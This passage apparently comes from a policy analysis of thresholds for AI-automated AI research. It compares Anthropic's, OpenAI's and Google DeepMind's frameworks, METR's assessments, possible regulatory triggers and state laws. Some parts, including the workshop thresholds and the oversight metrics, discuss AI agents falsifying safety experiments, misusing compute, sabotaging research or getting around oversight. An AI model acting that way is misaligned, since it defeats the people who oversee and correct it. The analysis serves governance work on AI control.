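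A progress multiplier of 2 is not enough to pass the test. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 index points a year and still do, but would now gain only 7 without AI because the easy discoveries have run out. Progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the test requires 30 points. Anthropic added this exclusion in July, reasoning that if other causes keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement".

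This makes sense if the danger is runaway progress. But it leaves out a laboratory where AI does most of the research at an ordinary pace, which people might also struggle to oversee. Other parts of the policy cover some of this gap. One threshold concerns AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies. In preparing its regular risk reports, Anthropic must also consider any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Both rules are at least partly deployment-based, because they depend on what the company lets its models do.

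### How the baseline can decide the result

The acceleration test requires the rate of progress to double, so its result depends heavily on the earlier rate. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Claude Mythos, quotes Anthropic's spring estimate of about 13.6 AECI points a year for the earlier trend, which puts the threshold at 27.2. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which would be just enough. But if the earlier trend was 15 points a year, as METR's estimate implies, the threshold was 30 and the recent trend fell just short. A difference of 1.4 points in the earlier rate changes the result, and nobody knows either trend that precisely.

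The threshold can also rise, because it is double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic achieved without significant help from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came from other causes, according to Zinner. If those causes lifted the pace from 15 to 20 points a year for three model generations, the threshold would rise from 30 to 40 points a year. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the overall trend from March 2024 to October 2025, so a doubling by METR's measure isn't necessarily a doubling under the policy.

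Anthropic's policy is also ambiguous about the rate the company would "expect" without AI, which could be the old trend or the rate it would achieve today without AI. By METR's best guesses, the current pace is twice the first but only 1.67 times the second. The old trend seems the more natural reading, because the other would make the attribution condition almost redundant.

Cotra also compares the present pace with an earlier one. On 6 November, she concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Although she works at METR, she was speaking for herself, and she had not seen the unredacted evidence.

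### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. This level measures assistance and resembles Greenblatt's scale of labor speed-up.

A model reaches OpenAI's higher level, *Critical*, if it meets either of two indicators. It meets the leading indicator if it is a research-scientist agent better than any human. It meets the lagging indicator if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months.

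OpenAI's fivefold pace is much harder to reach than Anthropic's doubling. With the same equal weights, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast, which would take an 81-fold labor speed-up. Even if Anthropic was progressing three times as fast as before, the top of METR's range, it would be well short of OpenAI's Critical level. A laboratory could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration while staying far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI's measure also requires deciding which improvements count as a generation.

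Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set separate levels for acceleration and automation in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The acceleration level requires that the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. The automation level requires that AI could do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", so two people who agreed that progress was 1.3 times as fast could still disagree about whether Google had reached the acceleration level.

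| Policy | Threshold | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, lower level | AI can do entry-level AI research work | Capability |
| Anthropic, 2025, upper level | AI can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Capability, described by its effect |
| Anthropic, July 2026, replacement test | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers | Capability |
| Anthropic, July 2026, acceleration test | Pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Effect, observed or expected |
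| OpenAI, 2025, High | AI is worth a research-engineer assistant for every researcher | Capability, described by the help it gives |
| OpenAI, 2025, Critical (leading) | AI is a superhuman research scientist | Capability |
| OpenAI, 2025, Critical (lagging) | A new generation takes a fifth of the time | Effect |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster | Effect |
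| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | AI could do the work of any AI research team at Google | Capability |

None of these thresholds is deployment-based. A company could hand most of its research to AI without reaching any of them, as long as people were still necessary and the pace had not increased enough.

### Anthropic's estimates in 2026

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR objected to the staff survey and also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model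 had automated research in an important field. METR also advised Anthropic to publish measures that would change earlier than the ones it had used.

By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, the scores of Anthropic's models were rising faster than before, and the company had to explain why. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the April system card, reports that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where one places the bend in the trend. Anthropic attributed the faster trend to advances by human researchers and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only about one point above the pre-Mythos trend, which is consistent with Mythos being a single jump.

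In April, the acceleration might have been large enough to meet the threshold, and Anthropic's case that it had not been met rested on what had caused the acceleration. By August, its argument had changed. Zinner reports that Anthropic now believed AI was a key reason the faster trends had continued, but put the acceleration suggested by its leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2".

METR calculated from figures in the private version of the August report that the factor was 1.97, just under the threshold of 2, and no available method can distinguish the two values. METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

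Later public estimates were lower. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and at 1.7 times in its document for Haiku 5.5. The lower figures do not mean that progress slowed in the autumn, because the estimates covered different models and Anthropic was still treating Mythos as a one-time jump, which left less of the rise to attribute to a steeper trend. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic wrote that a "change of slope" now fitted the scores better than a jump.

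### Three filings and a system card

In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, first filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amended version on 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred. It added that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, based on internal evaluations and projections for future models, according to the Romanian news report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

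METR published its assessment of Anthropic three days later. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic filed a second amendment to the prospectus, quoted by Zinner, announcing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

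Both statements can be true because the acceleration test applies to a company's pace of progress, and expected progress counts. Suppose progress is now 1.9 times as fast as the baseline, and Anthropic expects its next models to raise that to 2.2. Anthropic would meet the threshold because it expects the pace to double, even though the current model has not doubled it. On the replacement test, Mythos 5.2 is not close to being able to replace Anthropic's researchers, according to the card. METR, which had tested an early version of the model, thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate the company's research.

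A model's score is also weak evidence of how much that model speeds up research. Anthropic built Mythos 5.2 with help from earlier models, so its score partly reflects their contribution. The help Mythos 5.2 gives will show up in the scores of later models, so even the statement about the current model involved some forecasting.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz accepts that future models will meet the threshold but argues that Mythos 5.2 already had. He cites an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data, the estimate was 2 or higher. He argues that a company with a threshold of twice the earlier pace cannot use this evidence to rule out having crossed it.

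He is right that Anthropic can't rule this out, but whether it has to depends on who carries the burden of proof. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. It could hardly have made that case with a roughly one-in-three chance of a doubling. Under the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold only if it *determines* that it has. It can therefore report that it hasn't met the threshold if it thinks a doubling is somewhat less likely than not and doesn't expect to double its pace later.

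Mowshowitz also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below the threshold, because the early version that METR tested was better at AI research than the released one. That difference alone is weak evidence of a motive. Weakening the public model would do little to slow Anthropic's research if its staff could keep using a stronger one internally.

Outsiders cannot check the 10 November determination because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also redacted such forecasts from METR's report. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic promised "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration". Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

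### What Anthropic has to do now

Until February 2026, reaching such a threshold could have stopped Anthropic from training a model further. The company had pledged not to continue training a sufficiently capable model unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote its policy that month, partly because one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead.

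The present policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the AI research threshold, its own plans include:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
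- systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals;
- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than the outside participants in its bug bounty programs do.

Rodriguez describes the security and monitoring measures as steps that Anthropic planned to take by the time it reached the threshold. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched the security research projects, so it had at least started on one of these steps. But it treats the detailed goals in its safety roadmap as public targets against which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

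The recommendations for the industry are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not do much more harm with its models, and that insiders could not misuse them either. Anthropic counts its own chief executive among these insiders. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic has promised to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case, it must match their precautions. These situations might not arise while several companies compete closely and some have weaker safeguards.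 Anthropic may still pause voluntarily. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies create similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

Meeting the threshold can also make outside review compulsory. Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer examine any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model if the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees nearly everything. Anthropic asks for the findings within 30 days, and the reviewer publishes them. The policy calls a model highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. Anthropic's 10 November conclusion concerned its overall pace and future models, so it could argue that none of its current models requires a review. The filing does not settle this,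 because Anthropic removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model but did not name one that had crossed the threshold. It wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

The policy also requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and advises against using teams whose success depends entirely on the company and others like it. Because METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, critics cited by Mother Jones question whether METR can act as a real check. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees', though the company can decide how long that access lasts.

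The threshold does not limit how much research Anthropic may hand over to Claude. In its 2 November filing, the company wrote that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design future frontier models without substantial human oversight or understanding. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering a policy change that would preserve human control over this work. If the new rule restricted which tasks AI could do unsupervised, it would be deployment-based and would apply whether or not research was getting faster.

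## Which definition can trigger rules in time?

A trigger is a condition in a policy or law that obliges someone to act once it holds. Anthropic wrote its own trigger for AI research, and in November it decided for itself that it had met it. A government that wanted a rule for every developer would need a condition that also works on companies that would rather not meet it. It could put four questions to any candidate:

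- Does the trigger fire early enough for someone to act?
- Can someone outside the company observe it?
- Can the company avoid it by relabeling its work, or by not looking?
- Does it track the harm that people fear?

Each of the three definitions does badly on at least one of them:

| Test | Capability | Deployment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enough? | Often, but assistance may speed research up first | Yes, if the company needs approval before it hands work over | No, a doubling takes most of a year to confirm |
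| Visible from outside? | For released models | Only through the company's records | The pace roughly, the cause hardly at all |
| Hard to avoid? | No, the company can test weakly | No, it can keep a supervisor in name only | Partly, since it can blame other causes |
| Harm it tracks best | Theft of a dangerous model | Loss of human oversight | Progress too fast for safeguards |

### Two thresholds from a 2025 workshop

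The last test depends on which harm people have in mind. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, distinguish two. If agents do most of a company's research, people may lose track of it, and an agent with goals of its own could falsify a safety experiment or use the company's chips for something nobody approved. Separately, dangerous abilities might improve faster than governments and safety staff can respond. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, who agreed on a threshold for each danger and two measures to have in place by then:

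| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Agents automate most internal research and engineering | Agents can dramatically speed up improvement in catastrophic capabilities |
| How to tell | Giving up agents would cost the laboratory more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers | Agents could reach such capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and little human help |
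| First measure | Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its AI and assures its safety | The company rapidly tells its home government about catastrophic risks arising from AI-accelerated research |
| Second measure | Tools detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Security stops insiders, well-resourced attackers and AI systems from stealing critical software |

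"Little compute" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and "little human help" means at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Capabilities count as catastrophic if they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

A laboratory can reach Threshold One without handing over much work, even though the threshold sounds deployment-based. If laying off half the staff halves the research labor, giving up agents would remove more labor than the layoffs once the labor speed-up exceeds 2. METR's best guesses for Anthropic imply a labor speed-up of at least 2.7 with any of the weights used earlier. Anthropic had therefore probably crossed Threshold One by October 2026, while people still supervised everything Claude did in research. Triggering this early is an advantage for a safety measure, but outsiders can't check the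 comparison because no company will lay off half its researchers to test it.

Threshold Two is capability-based. Testing it directly would be reckless because it would mean letting agents try to reach catastrophic capabilities. Developers would have to rely on indirect signs, such as the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much agents help staff, and scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric and acknowledge that the threshold might never be crossed.

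They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", partly because most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A trigger that gave a year's warning would be too late for a company that had not yet begun to protect its models from a hostile state. The company has to begin such work at a much lower threshold than the one by which it must finish.

### Capability: the model a thief would get

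The best argument for a capability-based trigger is that models can be stolen. Someone who steals a model that can do AI research gets that ability even if the company never used it, so security has to match what the model can do. Testers can also apply this trigger before the company relies on the model.

The trigger may still come too late. A rule that applied only once AI replaced researchers would have missed Anthropic's acceleration in 2026. A lower threshold would be met sooner but is harder to judge, as Anthropic found with its entry-level threshold.

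A company can also get a low score by giving the model a small budget, using poor agent software, or testing only the public version while its staff use a stronger one. A law could close some of these gaps by requiring tests of the most capable internal model at fixed intervals and with a minimum budget. It could also treat a model as having crossed the threshold if the company misses a test, so that the company would gain nothing by skipping it.

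### Deployment: a decision the company makes

A company may discover an ability or a change of pace only after the fact, but it decides in advance what its agents may do. A rule about these permissions can therefore require an outside review before the company lets agents start large training runs or change safety tests without a person's approval. Such a rule also addresses the loss of oversight directly, because a company that lets agents do these things unsupervised has less control over its research, even if the research goes no faster.

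Unfortunately, the definition is easy to satisfy on paper. If one employee has to approve 300 changes in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, and the company can still truthfully report that a human approved them all. Companies could adjust their reported share of automated work just as easily. If a law had imposed duties on any company whose AI led at least 25 percent of its research, Anthropic, at 26 percent, could have escaped them by rating one in 25 of its AI-led tasks a level lower. Anthropic published its figure when nothing depended on it, but a legal duty would give every company a reason to give its AI lower ratings.

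A deployment-based trigger also misses a laboratory that doubles its pace while people still direct every task. Governments would then have half as long to prepare for each new model, and no rule would have taken effect.

### Effect: every route to faster progress

An effect-based trigger covers that laboratory, along with any other route to faster progress that the rule's drafters failed to foresee. It is also harder to evade by relabeling agents, because if a company's released models keep improving twice as fast, outsiders will eventually see it in the scores.

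Companies can more easily dispute the cause of an acceleration. If a trigger requires that AI caused it, as Anthropic's does, a company can credit new staff or chips instead, and outsiders would need confidential data to challenge that claim. A government that mainly feared institutions would fall behind could drop this condition, since they have equally little time whatever the cause. But it would need to know the cause to judge whether the acceleration is likely to lead to further acceleration.

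The greater problem is delay. Consider an index that rises 15 points a year until the pace doubles to 30. A company releases a model every two months, and each score lies about 2 points above or below the trend by chance. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to the pace of the indices discussed earlier. An analyst who fits a line to the models released since the change gets a slope with this standard error (the typical size of its chance error):

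standard error = scatter / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

After six months there are three models, two months apart. The first and last are a sixth of a year from the middle one, so the standard error is 2 / √(1/36 + 1/36), or about 8.5 points a year. It falls as more models come out:

| Time since the change | Models | Standard error | 95 percent range around a fitted pace of 30 |
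|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 8.5 | 13 to 47 |
| 8 months | 4 | 5.4 | 19 to 41 |
| 12 months | 6 | 2.9 | 24 to 36 |

The range still includes the old pace of 15 at six months but not at eight, when the analyst can say that progress has sped up, though perhaps by only a quarter. After a year, she can be fairly sure that the pace is at least 1.6 times the old one. By then, developers have made as much progress as they would have made in two years at the old pace. If the true pace is exactly 30, half of all estimates will fall below 30 however long she waits, so a rule that required proof of a full doubling might never trigger.

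She could get an answer sooner by checking how far the new models lie above the *old* trend. After six months the newest should be 7.5 points above it, nearly four times the usual scatter. However, a single large jump, as Claude Mythos may have been at Anthropic, would also put every later model above the old line. Fitting a new line takes longer because it allows for such a jump.

More data would also help. If the analyst could score a new internal model every month, the standard error after six months would be 5.7 instead of 8.5, provided that the models' errors were independent. If the company released a model only every four months, the analyst would have one new public score after six months, which is not enough to fit a slope. The effect-based definition therefore also depends on access to the company, even just to measure the pace.

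Anthropic's policy avoids some of the delay by counting expected acceleration, but outsiders can check an expectation even less well than a measurement.

### What could a regulator measure?

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics that companies, governments and independent groups could track. Several of the team worked at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They group the metrics by how someone would collect them, but most also fit one of the three definitions:

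| Kind | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on research tasks; results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks |
| Deployment | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; researchers' use of time; number of researchers and spread of their performance; division of computing power among uses; capital share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |
| Effect on progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance; staff estimates of productivity |
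| Effect on oversight | Rate at which safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

The last row lies outside the three definitions, but it is the most direct evidence of whether people are losing control of research. If a company's AI does more of the work and reviewers find more serious faults only after the results are in use, oversight is getting worse whether or not progress is faster.

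The *capital share* is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power. It should rise as AI takes over work that a company used to pay people for. It is easy to calculate and audit from existing accounts, but it can also rise for other reasons. If a laboratory spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on everything else, its capital share is 80 percent. If it then adds $100 million for a larger training run, the share rises to 90 percent, even if AI has taken over no more tasks. Chan and colleagues suggest also looking at how the company divides its computing power, because a growing share for internal agents is better evidence of automation than a bigger training run.

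A company could track researchers' time with software that sorts their on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output. A shift from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation, and hours spent on review would show how much oversight people exercise. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may reasonably object to the surveillance.

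Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring the effect, but it doesn't show what caused it. Many of the other metrics change only after automation has happened. A high share of automated work isn't reassuring even if it has had little effect so far, because automating one last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the share.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps combining the figures for the whole industry. Combined figures would protect companies' secrets and could warn a government that automation is spreading, but they couldn't trigger a duty for any one company because they wouldn't show whose research had changed. The researchers also expect that companies might understate automation for fear of intervention, so they suggest that independent groups corroborate the figures.

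### What do existing laws use?

California's frontier AI law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), regulates developers by size. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company can work out both figures before training begins. The law also requires the state agency that reviews these definitions each year to consider whether outsiders can verify them, which is similar to the second of the four tests. But neither figure shows whether people or AI systems do the research.

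The law relies on capability thresholds that companies set themselves. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a company included a test for automated research in its framework, that test would become legally binding. The law does not require such a test, and none of its duties for developers starts at a given level of automation or acceleration. Under its definition, rapid progress counts as a catastrophic risk only if it leads to AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

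The law covers internal use in more detail, though it reserves the word "deploy" for giving a model to outsiders. Large developers must describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how they manage the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send a state agency a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. These duties come close to a deployment-based trigger, but they apply to every kind of internal use, and the law does not define "extensively".

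According to an analysis by the California Legislature, one amendment removed these summaries from the public disclosure requirements and made them confidential, and another cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to have to submit the summaries.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's wording, including the duties on internal use. Like California's law, it gives developers no duty that begins at a set level of automation or acceleration, but it adds a yearly independent audit. Auditors may see the unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. California and New York only require companies to describe how they use outside assessors,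 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor could at least check whether a company had followed its own thresholds, though not whether those thresholds were any good.

These protections are not yet in force. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonized, so New York's probably has the same gap.

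The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires them to consider four risks, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, and they set their own risk tiers.

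Two provisions in the code could catch automated research early. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also reassess its whole framework if it has reason to believe that a material change in how it develops models will foreseeably make their risks unacceptable. Handing most research to AI could be such a change. However, the company makes that judgment itself, and it could decide that the change is safe enough to need no reassessment.

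### Combining triggers

A rule could use several triggers and act when *any* of them fires, or only when *all* of them do. The detection example shows the difference. Suppose an effect-based trigger fires when the fitted pace reaches 22.5 points a year, halfway between the old pace and a doubling. After six months, it catches a real doubling 81 percent of the time, but it also fires 19 percent of the time when nothing has changed. Now add a second trigger, such as a capability test, that is equally reliable and makes independent mistakes:

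| Rule | Catches a real change | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Effect-based trigger alone | 81 percent | 19 percent |
| Either trigger fires | 96 percent | 34 percent |
| Both triggers fire | 66 percent | 4 percent |

Real triggers would share some mistakes, so combining them would help less than in this calculation. Still, the calculation suggests using "either" for minor measures, such as a confidential report or an outside evaluation, where a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work. "Both" is better suited to a more disruptive measure, such as delaying a training run. But a company can then block the whole rule by avoiding one condition, so the conditions should be hardest to avoid where the stakes are highest.

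Different triggers can also set off different measures. Clymer and colleagues tie security against theft and disclosure to governments to the same threshold, but the two need different amounts of warning. Security takes years to build, and the need for it depends on what a thief could do with the model, so a modest capability should trigger it. A company can write to its government within days, so even a late trigger, such as a faster pace of progress, can work for disclosure. Monitoring tools should be running before a company lets agents work unsupervised, so the decision to allow unsupervised work is the natural trigger for them.
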